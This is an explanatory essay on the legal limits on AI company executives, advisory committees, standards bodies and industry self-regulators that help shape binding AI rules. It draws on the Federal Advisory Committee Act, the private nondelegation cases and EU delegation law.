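# Legal limits on industry insiders and private bodies that shape binding AI rules

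## How outsiders shape AI rules, and which laws apply

On 25 March 2026 President Donald Trump appointed the first thirteen members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a committee that gives the White House advice from outside government. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, Michael Dell, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. All eight lead, led or founded companies that build AI models, sell the chips and computers that models run on, or invest in such companies. Two more members, Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard, run nuclear energy companies. Fred Ehrsam co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and David Friedberg is an investor who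 founded a farming-technology company. The physicist John Martinis is the only university scientist.

Earlier councils had fewer chief executives. Eight of the fifteen people who served in Trump's first term were university scientists and only two were chief executives, as Taylor reported in *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026); companies usually sent their heads of research instead. Trump's own order of January 2025 calls for members with "diverse perspectives and expertise", a phrase the American Educational Research Association highlighted in *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). The White House said in March that it would add members, up to a limit of 24, so the balance could still shift. The March list also leaves out direct competitors of the AI companies that have seats. It has nobody from Microsoft, and neither Sam Altman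 of OpenAI nor Elon Musk, as Goldman noted in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (2026).

A White House task force of government officials, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October and agreed to commission PCAST to write a report on AI risk. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. PCAST's members, who include the chief executive of one AI developer and a co-founder of another, will therefore advise on how to hold AI developers accountable.

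Still, nobody on the council can make a rule. Nor can the task force, which has no statutory authority, as Stan pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Any influence the thirteen have comes through officials who listen to them. Other outsiders are closer to the rules. Some write technical standards that laws later cite, and others want to run the body that imposes fines. Knowing how a rule becomes binding helps explain why the law treats these people very differently.

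### How a binding rule comes about

In the United States, a rule can bind a private company by three main routes. The first is a statute passed by Congress. Outsiders lobby members, testify at hearings and sometimes hand over draft text. Professional lobbyists must register, but the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), the 1972 law on outside advice to government, covers only the executive branch.

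Most of the detail in American law comes by the second route, agency regulation. Congress gives an agency power over some subject, and the agency then writes rules that have the force of law. If a rule is significant, a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, reviews the draft before the public sees it. Outsiders can ask that office for a meeting. Susan Dudley, who once ran it, describes meetings of about 30 minutes at most, in which officials may ask clarifying questions but do not share information about the draft. The agency then publishes a notice of the proposed rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021), the notice must give the legal authority for the rule and its terms or subject, and "interested persons" must get a chance to comment, typically for at least 30 days. The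 agency must review those comments before it issues the final rule.

Anyone can read the public comments on a proposed rule, but it is much harder to find out who helped the agency before it published the notice, when the draft was still easy to change. Much of the law on outside influence concerns that earlier stage.

The third route is the executive order, a written directive from the President. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that no statute gives the President a general power to issue such orders, though lawyers accept that power as part of the office. An order has legal force only where the Constitution or a statute supports it. Orders are mostly addressed to officials and affect private people "only indirectly", according to a passage quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. For instance, the President can order an agency to start writing a regulation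 or to change how it buys software. The President does not have to publish a draft or invite comments, so an adviser the President listens to can influence an order without leaving a public record, unless some other law requires one.

In late September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026), but it is not legally binding. The White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), but the task force's first meeting took up no new laws or rules. To give the accord legal force, officials would need a statute, a regulation or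 an order with a proper legal basis, and the companies that signed it would have helped shape the text before any public procedure began.

In the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amend and adopt it. A regulation, such as the AI Act of 2024, applies directly in every member state. The Commission can then add detail through two kinds of act. Delegated acts supplement or amend non-essential parts of the law, and Parliament or the Council can object to them. Implementing acts set uniform conditions for applying the law, and a committee of national officials usually oversees them.

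Outsiders answer the Commission's consultations and sit in its expert groups. They also write harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Writing these standards gives private authors unusual influence, because a company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat its product as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise.

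### Five forms of influence

It is convenient to arrange outsiders by how much power they have, starting with the least.

An informal adviser has access to officials but no formal power. In August 2026 the White House went over a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it, as Fortune reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the companies changed the framework a great deal or not at all.

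Some advisers take a temporary government post, which brings them under ethics rules. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became Trump's "AI and crypto czar", was a special government employee, a temporary employee who can serve at most 130 days a year. He did not have to sell his assets or disclose them publicly, but he did have to recuse himself from some matters under conflict-of-interest rules, according to Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). When his days ran out in March 2026, he moved within a week to co-chairing PCAST with Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, as Mitchell reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (2026). The move put him in a different legal category of outsider, though he was presumably still giving much the same advice to the same people.

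An official committee, such as PCAST, has a mandate and a membership list. Another such committee advises the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that issues the government's guidance on AI risk. Before that committee met in June 2026, NIST (2026) published the dates and times and announced that it would close part of the meeting under exemptions in FACA. Whether a group counts as an official committee can be disputed in court. In November 2026 the watchdog groups CREW, Public Citizen and POGO sued the Defense Department over "Project Meridian", a panel on the future of warfare whose announced members include Elon Musk and the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the groups allege that the department created an advisory committee and ignored the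 law that governs it.

A standard might specify how to test a model, what to record, or what counts as an adequate safeguard. Standards bodies are usually private, and companies send many of the engineers who draft the standards. A standard is voluntary when it is published, but it can become law if a legislature or agency cites it in a binding text, which lawyers call incorporation by reference.

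An auditor judges a particular company. The September accord promises independent audits but creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). Under such an accord, a bad audit is embarrassing. If a statute required a clean audit before any company could release a model, the same auditor, using the same checklist, would control who may do business.

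A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a body that an industry runs or funds, and that writes rules for its members and punishes those who break them. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI may get a similar body, because under the White House plan task force chair Jay Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up an SRO for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

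Different laws limit these forms.

| Form of influence | Main law that limits it | The limit in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Informal adviser | Ethics law | Anyone who takes a government post, even a temporary one, must stay out of matters that touch their own money. People who merely talk to officials face few limits. |
| Official committee | FACA | A group with outside members that advises the executive branch must have a charter and balanced membership, and must work in the open. |
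| Author of a standard | Antitrust law | Competitors may write a standard together, but may not use it to fix prices or shut out a rival. |
| Auditor | Private nondelegation doctrine | If a company legally needs the auditor's approval, a public body must supervise the auditor. |
| Self-regulator | Private nondelegation doctrine and the Appointments Clause | A private body may not govern without an agency over it, and people in permanent posts with significant federal authority must take office as the Constitution prescribes. |
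| Outside body with a task under EU law | EU rules on delegation | The Commission may hand over narrow tasks that it can check, but not broad policy choices. |

The laws match these forms of influence only roughly. Antitrust law applies to self-regulators as well as standards bodies, since both bring competitors together, and an executive on an official committee may have an ethics problem in addition to the committee's own duties under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA).

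### Advising, drafting, deciding and enforcing

Titles such as "adviser" or "authority" say little about what a person may lawfully do. Courts look at the function, and four functions matter.

Advising means offering an opinion that an official may ignore. Drafting means supplying the text of a rule, which has no force until an official adopts it. Deciding means making that text binding. Enforcing means applying the rule to someone by investigating, charging or fining them.

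One way to distinguish the roles outsiders play is to ask what happens if the responsible officials do nothing. If the White House does not act on a PCAST report, no company's duties change. Likewise, a draft standard that no agency adopts remains a draft. But if a private body can decide on a rule, that rule binds people without any official acting, and if the body can enforce rules, a company may have to pay a fine before any official has reviewed the case.

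The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) recounts the leading American cases, which fall along this line. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and the miners decide, by agreement, wages and hours for smaller producers too. In 1940 it upheld a revised law under which boards of coal producers drafted minimum prices and a federal commission could "approve, disapprove, or modify" them. The Court accepted this arrangement because the boards worked under the commission's authority and surveillance, a requirement often called the subordination test. Judges now disagree about enforcement. Congress let a private horse racing authority investigate and fine people in the sport, with review by the Federal Trade Commission afterwards, and two federal appeals courts have reached opposite conclusions on whether that is constitutional.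 In September 2026 requests for Supreme Court review were pending in both cases.

In practice, these functions blur. Suppose an agency has three people who understand how to test a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) and receives a 200-page draft standard from the companies that build such models. It may well adopt the draft unchanged. On paper the companies drafted and the agency decided, but it is fair to question how much the agency really decided. One of the main disputes is whether a court should consider that or only who signed.

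### Law from coal, telephones and horse racing

Almost none of this law was developed for AI. The Congressional Research Service discusses cases about coal, horse racing and, in a 2025 Supreme Court case, a telecommunications fund, but none about AI. The classic antitrust cases on technical standards concern boiler parts and electrical conduit. The EU's limits on delegation come from *Meroni* (1958), a judgment about a scrap iron scheme. FACA dates from 1972 and covers advice on any subject.

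Lawyers therefore argue about AI by analogy, and the analogies are imperfect. As in the coal cases, large companies would be shaping the rules for their smaller competitors. But a commission could check a proposed coal price against costs and sales that it could look up for itself, while the company that built an unreleased AI model holds much of the information an agency would need about it. This could be a reason to let companies draft the rules, since they know the most, or a reason to distrust official approval of their drafts, since the agency cannot check them. The case law does not settle which interpretation is right.

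There are four main views on the role outsiders should have in making AI rules. The most permissive is that they may advise on and even draft the rules, as long as a public official makes the decision. Others worry less about who drafts the rules than about secrecy, and argue that outside advice to government must be given in public, by a balanced group. A stricter constitutional view is that private bodies may not hold regulatory power over an industry, least of all the power to punish. Some people want the government to write AI safety standards itself, even where the law would let industry write them.

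## The case that outsiders may advise and draft if officials decide

The most permissive view is that AI companies may legally write the first draft of a rule, or even the final one, as long as an official can reject it. On this view, it does not matter how self-interested the drafters are.

The law today more or less lets outsiders advise and draft if officials decide. The Supreme Court accepted the idea in 1940, in a case about an industry that drafted rules for itself, and again in 2025, in a case about an agency that seemed to approve whatever it received. Both situations are likely to come up with AI.

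### Coal producers propose, a commission decides

In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the coal law that Congress had revised after the Court's 1936 ruling. About twenty district boards of producers proposed minimum prices, either on their own initiative or on the orders of the National Bituminous Coal Commission. The Commission could change or reject each proposal. Congress had also set out what the prices had to reflect, such as the average cost of production in an area and the relative market value of different grades of coal.

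A member of the scheme who sold below the minimum price broke the industry code, and courts would not enforce the contract. A producer who stayed out owed a tax of 19½ percent on its sales, and the Court described this tax as a sanction. The Sunshine Anthracite Coal Company, which mined coal in Arkansas and had not joined, sued to stop the government from collecting the tax. It argued, among other things, that Congress had unlawfully given away legislative power.

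In a few sentences, the Court rejected the idea that the industry was making law. The Court called the scheme "unquestionably valid" because the Commission, not the boards, set the prices. The subordination test comes from this passage. Only Justice James McReynolds disagreed, and he thought the whole act was beyond Congress's power.

The people who drafted the prices sold coal and had a stake in the outcome, since a high minimum price could hurt a rival who was able to sell more cheaply. The Court noted that if the industry had fixed prices on its own, it would have broken the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The Commission's decision therefore made the difference between an illegal cartel and a valid regulation.

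This argument suggests that the leading AI developers could draft safety tests that their smaller competitors would have to pass. Congress would first have to give an agency the power to adopt such tests, and the agency would have to be free to reject or rewrite the draft.

### The telephone fund

The Supreme Court returned to the subordination test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned the payments that Congress requires telecommunications companies, known as carriers, to make into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is responsible for the fund, but a private non-profit corporation, the Universal Service Administrative Company (which the Court called the Administrator), manages it day to day.

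Each carrier owes a percentage of its projected revenue for the quarter. To calculate this percentage, called the contribution factor, the FCC divides the fund's projected expenses for the quarter by the projected revenue of all contributing carriers, as the Supreme Court explained. For the first quarter of 2022 the factor was 25.2 percent, so a carrier that expected $10 million in revenue owed $2.52 million. The group Consumers' Research challenged that factor in court, arguing in part that the FCC had let a private company set it.

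The Court went through the quarterly procedure in some detail:

1. Carriers report their expected revenue on FCC forms, and the Administrator adds up the figures.
2. The Administrator estimates what the subsidy programmes will cost. This takes more effort, but the FCC's rules already fix who qualifies, give formulas for the subsidies and cap some of the spending. Where the rules are unclear, the Administrator has to ask the FCC.
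3. The Administrator publicly reports its projections to the FCC, with supporting documents. Expense projections are due at least 60 days before the quarter starts and revenue projections at least 30 days before.
4. The FCC reviews the projections, revises them if necessary, sets the contribution factor and publishes it.
5. The FCC has 14 more days in which to change the factor, after which its regulations treat the factor as "deemed approved".

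The FCC also appointed the Administrator's board and approved its budget. FCC rules barred the Administrator from making policy, and anyone who objected to the Administrator's actions could ask the FCC to decide the matter afresh. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, concluded that the FCC was in charge throughout and that the Administrator only made recommendations. Three justices dissented.

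Consumers' Research argued that the words "deemed approved" meant the Administrator's figures could become law without formal FCC approval, because nobody had objected. The Supreme Court answered that the FCC had already reviewed the projections and issued the factor by the time the 14 days began. The deadline only ended the FCC's chance to change its mind. This answer depends on the FCC having acted first, so it would not obviously protect an AI statute under which an industry draft became binding if officials did not respond within two weeks.

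The Fifth Circuit had ruled against the FCC on a different theory, holding that Congress's grant of power to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on the Administrator were unconstitutional in combination, even if each was lawful alone. The Supreme Court disagreed. The ordinary nondelegation doctrine stops agencies from legislating, the private one stops private bodies from governing, and a scheme that violates neither does not become unlawful by coming close to violating both. This matters for AI because Congress would probably leave the details of a future statute to an agency, which would rely on industry to supply them.

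The reach of the 2025 decision is less clear. The Court described the Administrator's work as "accounting functions", and it involved little policy. An AI standard might require a policy judgement, such as how much help with a dangerous task a model may give before its developer must withhold the model. Supporters of private drafting therefore also need the coal case. The Court upheld the coal boards' role even though they had to use real judgement to propose prices that were "just and equitable" between producers. But neither case involved a private body that investigates or fines people, the issue that now divides the appeals courts over horse racing.

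### One doctrine or several

Some lawyers would go further than the Court. *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Volokh 2023) argues that the Constitution contains no general rule against giving power to private parties. In Volokh's account, judges who invoke such a rule are mixing up several limits that also apply to public bodies. He sorts these limits by the kind of problem each one addresses.

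Sometimes the problem is that Congress has handed over too much power. In an example Volokh borrows from the scholar Gary Lawson, Congress outlaws all transactions that fail to promote "goodness and niceness" and sets up a commission to decide what that means. To fix this, Congress has to narrow the grant by supplying an "intelligible principle" that guides whoever receives the power. Volokh finds no stricter version of this requirement for private recipients. By his count, the Supreme Court has upheld private delegations at least four times and has never used this principle to strike one down.

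A limit on the recipient bars a particular person from holding a power that Congress may be free to grant. The main example is the Appointments Clause, which says how people with significant federal authority must take office. Congress can fix a violation by having the President nominate the person and the Senate confirm them, or by giving the power to someone who already holds office properly. The clause doesn't cover people whose duties are temporary, which makes some private arrangements easier.

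Other limits concern how a power is used, and most of these come from the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a mayor who also sat as a judge received part of his pay from the fines of people he convicted. The arrangement was unconstitutional even though he was a public official. Volokh puts the 1936 coal case in this group too, because he thinks the real problem was that companies with money at stake were regulating their competitors. Changing how decision-makers are paid or adding neutral review can cure this kind of bias.

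The dispute over Amtrak, the passenger railway, shows why it matters whether the objection is to a body's private status or to its self-interest. A federal appeals court first held that Congress could not give Amtrak regulatory power because Amtrak was private. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government and sent the case back. The appeals court struck the scheme down again, this time because Amtrak had to maximise its profits while competing with freight railroads for track. Volokh thinks the second ruling identified the actual problem, which Amtrak's public status did not solve.

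Suppose Congress required AI developers to follow whatever safety standard a private body publishes, including all future versions. Volokh discusses this kind of open-ended reference to outside rules. It may give away too much of Congress's power. The private body may not be exercising federal authority if it wrote the standard for its own purposes. Whether the scheme violates due process depends on whether the standard's writers gain from one version over another, and AI companies that wrote their own standard very likely would. Most of these worries would shrink if an agency had to approve each version. The agency would work under limits set by Congress, its head would be properly appointed, and someone without a stake in the product would have reviewed the text. The rule that officials must decide therefore looks sensible even to someone who rejects a special doctrine for private bodies.

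Volokh concedes that private status can matter in practice. Private organisations may have weaker procedures and stronger financial biases, and a corporation cannot be an officer of the United States. He considers the horse racing authority unconstitutional because it lacks proper appointments.

His main thesis, that there is no private nondelegation doctrine, has been harder to argue in court since 2025. In *Consumers' Research* the Court treated the private doctrine as separate from the ordinary nondelegation doctrine, and said a law violates it when the law "allows non-governmental entities to govern". The Court found no violation, so it did not have to explain where the private doctrine comes from or whether a better appointments process would satisfy it.

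### Why let AI companies write the draft

The cases show that private drafting can be lawful. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that for AI it is also wise. They call private standards a "second-best" solution, meaning that the right comparison is with real regulators rather than ideal ones. Their preferred system gives officials less to do than the Court's cases assume. Standards would mostly stay voluntary, while the government would hold companies to their promises, police collusion, and retain the threat of regulation.

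Supporters of outside involvement argue largely from expertise. New AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 in the private sector, which agencies cannot match, and knowledge about medical AI does not transfer easily to self-driving cars. Companies also see firsthand how their systems fail and which fixes work.

The other large consideration is speed, since rulemaking can take years and regulators tend to hear about developments late. European officials spent more than a year on a draft of the AI Act that assumed each system would serve a particular use. Then ChatGPT appeared, and they had to rework the draft to cover general-purpose models. Mueller and Yoo make a similar point about laws that single out models by the amount of computation used in training. The AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set one at 10^26.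 A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly matched leading Western models with much less computation, although some analysts dispute its cost figures.

They cite precedents from the internet. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi had better range and speed and won in the market. When Tim Berners-Lee and other web developers lost patience with the slow pace of the Internet Engineering Task Force, they founded another standards body, the World Wide Web Consortium. By contrast, the US government's attempt to standardise encryption hardware that would let police read messages, the "Clipper Chip", attracted few users and failed within a few years.

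These examples carry less weight for AI safety than they may seem to. A maker of wireless devices adopts Wi-Fi because a device that cannot connect is useless, but companies have no such need for a safety test. Mueller and Yoo admit that some standards, such as those against algorithmic bias, would cost companies money and bring no immediate benefit. They expect public criticism, lawsuits and the threat of regulation to supply the missing motive. Courts may, for instance, count compliance with a standard as evidence that a company took reasonable care. These pressures could work, but the threat of regulation depends on the government's ability to carry it out, and Mueller and Yoo themselves argue that the government is slow and short of experts.

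They concede other limits too:

- Large companies can steer a standard so that it raises costs for smaller rivals. They employ people who do nothing but standards work, while civil society groups often cannot afford to take part. If such groups made up 15 percent of a body's members, the rest could in theory declare a consensus over their objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of stakeholders and paying for weaker groups to participate.
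- Writing a standard too early can produce one that gives only an illusion of safety. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization planned a grand design for computer networks, with the support of many governments, and lost to simpler protocols that engineers had already tried out.
- The public may have trouble reading the result. The main international standard on managing AI costs 199 Swiss francs.

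Gavoor (2026), in *Governing AI Without Agencies*, reaches a similar conclusion from the weakness of the agencies. Congress is slow and divided. In most cases, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Companies can challenge new rules more easily and have stronger procedural protections when an agency tries to enforce one. Gavoor therefore expects most AI governance in the near term to come from industry self-regulation. This could range from voluntary codes to organisations with enforceable rulebooks and audits, which punish members by withdrawing certification or market access. The federal government could strengthen such bodies through its purchasing, and Congress could later write their rules into law and override conflicting state laws. Gavoor names antitrust law as the central constraint.

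Companies have their own reasons to support this arrangement. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, quotes Gavoor's observation that firms regulate themselves partly "to stave off federal or state intervention". The article describes a possible digital counterpart to FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulator, which industry would design and Congress would then empower. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, AI labs and lawmakers have both rallied behind the idea of a FINRA for AI. Cato says the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews FINRA's rules and keeps authority over consequential decisions. An AI version with that much review would fit the Court's cases fairly well, but the review would slow it down, and speed was one of the main reasons for letting industry write the rules.

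### When officials cannot judge the draft

The stronger the case for relying on outside experts, the less an agency's approval seems to add. City Journal even claims that nobody in government can or should try to work out how to regulate AI, and an official who believed that would approve whatever outsiders drafted.

Consumers' Research made a similar complaint about the telephone fund, arguing that the FCC's approval was mere "rubber-stamping" because the agency seldom changed the Administrator's projections. The Supreme Court replied that the frequency of changes is legally irrelevant. It is enough that a private party's recommendations cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". The Court took the same approach in 1940, when it did not ask how often the Commission rejected the coal boards' prices.

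Its main reason was that a high approval rate is hard to interpret. The rate could mean that the FCC was not paying attention. It could also mean that the two sides had already settled their differences, since former FCC commissioners had told the Court that the Administrator shares its projections informally before submitting them. Or there may have been little to argue about, because the FCC's rules left the Administrator little room.

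This is a reasonable answer, at least for a court. Judges are poorly placed to measure how carefully an official considered a draft, and an agency that feared such a test could make a few pointless edits to every draft. Still, the innocent explanations fit AI less well. A company that drafts a test for dangerous capabilities has far more discretion than an administrator who fills in an FCC formula. Informal discussion before publication might produce real scrutiny, but people who weren't there could not tell. The Court also did not consider an agency that reads every page carefully but lacks the knowledge to spot what is wrong.

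So an agency with three AI specialists could adopt a 200-page industry draft unchanged and probably still pass the subordination test, provided it had the power to refuse. Mueller and Yoo note that chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and the firms that build on their models often want different things, and these differences may be the most practical check available. A company that stands to lose from a clause on page 140 has good reason to hire engineers to explain the clause's effects to the agency during the public comment period.

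## The case that outside advice must be given in public

Open-government groups want the public to see what outsiders tell officials before an agency proposes a rule, while the draft is still easy to change. Engineers at a rival company, for example, can object to a clause only if they have seen it.

Four of these groups have sued the government over panels of outside advisers: Public Citizen, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which sued over a national commission on AI. They accept that outsiders should advise the government, but they object when officials take advice in secret or from one side only. POGO has even urged the government to revive an advisory committee that the Trump administration closed.

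CREW, Public Citizen and POGO object to the secrecy and membership of Project Meridian, the Pentagon panel on the future of warfare. They say that it had already met in private at least twice by early November 2026, and that Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey lead defence contractors with a financial interest in what it recommends. They found nobody among the announced members who would speak up about the risks of relying on AI in war. They want the panel to stop until the Defense Department follows the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), but they don't ask the court to ban contractors from advising the Pentagon.

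The Defense Secretary can reject anything the panel recommends, as someone who holds the permissive view would reply, but if he has heard only one side, he may not know why he should. Open meetings help because an outsider can point out a mistake while he is still deciding. But meeting in public doesn't change who sits on a panel of eight chip and cloud executives. The demand for balance addresses this by putting a critic on the panel.

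### Why Congress passed the act

Outside advisory committees had multiplied so much by 1970 that a House committee called for a government-wide policy on when they were worth the time and expense, according to Stuessy and Marchsteiner's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024), an overview for Congress. The Senate committee that handled the 1972 bill warned that "subjective influence not in the public interest" could sway federal decision-makers without public scrutiny.

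The House committee feared that special interest groups would "use their membership on such bodies to promote their private concerns". Its example was an Industrial Waste Committee whose members all came from industry, with none from conservation, clean water or consumer groups. Industry was advising the government on its own waste, much as the AI executives on PCAST will now advise the government on the control of AI models.

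Lawyers also argue that officials borrow authority from the committees that advise them. Interfaith Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which challenges a religious liberty commission that Trump set up, cites a 1993 appeals court opinion on this point. The judges thought that FACA committees have "a kind of political legitimacy as representative bodies", which an official draws on when endorsing their advice. A recommendation from a council of experts carries more weight than one from a few of the official's friends. If the council represents only one side, the public gives its advice more credit than it deserves.

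Congress also found that advisory committees were often useful, but that the government should keep their number "to the minimum necessary" and close those that had served their purpose. Both critics and defenders of the recent cuts can therefore cite the act.

### How a committee works under the act

The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024), covers any committee, panel, task force "or other similar group" that the President or an agency has "established or utilized" to obtain advice. It also covers committees that Congress creates for that purpose. A panel that meets this definition is covered even if it is called a "project."

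"Established" is fairly easy to apply. The General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees advisory committees, reads "utilized" much more narrowly than its ordinary meaning, which would seem to cover any group whose advice officials use. GSA's regulation, which appears in the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), requires that the President or an agency exercise "actual management or control" over the group. An AI trade association could run its own safety committee and send the government a recommendation every month. The committee would stay outside the act even if officials followed every recommendation, as long as they did not manage or control it.

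Suppose the Commerce Department wanted a standing panel to recommend safety tests for frontier models. The secretary would first consult GSA and explain in writing why the panel was essential and why no other committee or government source could supply the same information. The department would then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. At least a week later, it could file a charter with the congressional committees that oversee it. The charter sets out the panel's purpose, the official who will receive its advice, its expected cost and how often it will meet. The panel may not meet or do anything else until the department files the charter. If Congress or the President had ordered the panel, the department would not have to justify it, but it would still need the charter.

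The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a panel's members to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the panel has to do. It also requires provisions to keep the appointing official, or any special interest, from inappropriately influencing the advice. GSA's regulation asks agencies to consider whom the recommendations might affect and to recruit widely. For a panel on model tests, that would seem to mean including smaller developers and people who use the models, as well as the largest companies. But the rules set no quota, and the officials who judge the balance also choose the members. In 2010, President Barack Obama told agencies to stop appointing federally registered lobbyists, but that would not have stopped them from appointing a chief executive who had never registered.

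A government employee, the designated federal officer, must call or approve every meeting, attend all of it, and end it if the public interest requires. This officer also approves the agenda, except for committees that advise the President, such as PCAST.

Agencies normally announce committee meetings at least seven days ahead. Anyone may attend or send in a written statement, but they may speak only if the agency's guidelines allow it. The agency head can close all or part of a meeting on grounds that federal open-meetings law permits, such as protecting classified information or trade secrets, but must give the reasons in writing. The committee must keep detailed minutes even of closed sessions. The public may inspect those minutes, along with drafts, working papers and other material prepared for the committee, unless a Freedom of Information Act exemption applies.

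The act is consistent with the permissive view of who decides. Unless a statute or the President provides otherwise, committees only advise, and "the President or an officer of the Federal Government" makes the final decisions. But after a presidential committee issues a public report, the President must, within a year, send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. Trump will therefore have to respond to Congress if PCAST publishes its report on AI risk, but he would not have to if one of its members advised him by phone.

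A committee ends after two years unless the President or agency renews it, or Congress has set a different term. In autumn 2025 Trump extended a list of presidential committees to 30 September 2027, according to the Federal Register's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

### Who falls outside it

| Group outside the act | Operative words | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Panels of government staff | "composed wholly of full-time, or permanent part-time, officers or employees" | One outside member is enough to bring a panel under the act. |
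| Committees of the National Academies | "created by the National Academy of Sciences" | An agency may use the advice only if it did not control the committee. |
| Committees of the CIA and the Federal Reserve | "established or utilized by" either body | None. |
| Committees of the Director of National Intelligence's office | "for reasons of national security" | The Director must decide that the committee cannot comply. |
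| Homeland Security committees | "may be exempted by the Secretary" | The Secretary must publish the committee's purpose and membership. |
| People consulted one by one | "individual rather than consensus advice is sought" | This wording comes from GSA's regulation, not the act. |

Congress added the National Academies to the list in 1997 and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2010, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States.

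For AI, the treatment of individual advice probably matters most. GSA's examples of such advice include roundtables, listening sessions, and meetings with small groups of experts who do not meet regularly or make collective recommendations. Officials may also hear a trade association's settled views, or help companies develop guidance for themselves. An official could therefore meet the heads of five AI companies one after another and hear the same request from each without needing a charter. If the five met regularly at the official's invitation and agreed on a joint recommendation, the act would probably apply. The White House's talks with AI companies about its evaluation framework may be lawful under this distinction, but outsiders know too little about them to tell.

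### The AI Safety and Security Board

The Homeland Security Secretary's power is unusual because it can exempt a committee from the entire Federal Advisory Committee Act. The U.S. Code's *Advisory committees* requires the Secretary only to announce the committee in the Federal Register and identify its purpose and members.

In 2024 the Biden administration used this power to exempt the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which would advise the Secretary and the companies that run critical infrastructure on using AI safely. The board had more than twenty members, including technology executives, civil rights leaders, academics and policymakers, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024). The Department of Homeland Security justified the exemption by citing "the sensitive nature of the subject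 matter involved".

Sensitive subject matter, such as how an attacker might use AI against the power grid, is a good reason to close a meeting, and the act already allows that. It seems a much weaker reason to drop the requirement of balanced membership, which reveals no secrets. The board's membership was more varied than PCAST's, so a committee the act covers can be less balanced than one it doesn't cover. But the Secretary chose that variety, and the next Secretary could have replaced the civil rights leaders with more executives.

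That never came up, because the next Secretary closed the board. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) ended the board and seven other groups on 7 March 2025, less than a year after the board's launch. The department cited Trump's order to cut unnecessary bodies and said the closures were in its own best interest. It gave no reason specific to AI.

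### How the act differs from the Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records that an agency already has, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2020) in EPIC's case about the AI commission, called FOIA backward-looking and the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) forward-looking. It held that both can apply to the same body.

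FACA requires a committee to announce its meetings, let the public attend and keep minutes. A FOIA request cannot get anyone into a meeting, and it yields no record of what was said if nobody took notes. Agencies may not make people file FOIA requests for records that FACA makes public.

FACA matters most for groups that advise the President, because FOIA generally does not cover White House units that only give advice. Courts have held, for example, that the Council of Economic Advisers is not an "agency" under FOIA. PCAST also only gives advice, so a FOIA request for its own files might well fail, although a department that supports its work could hold copies.

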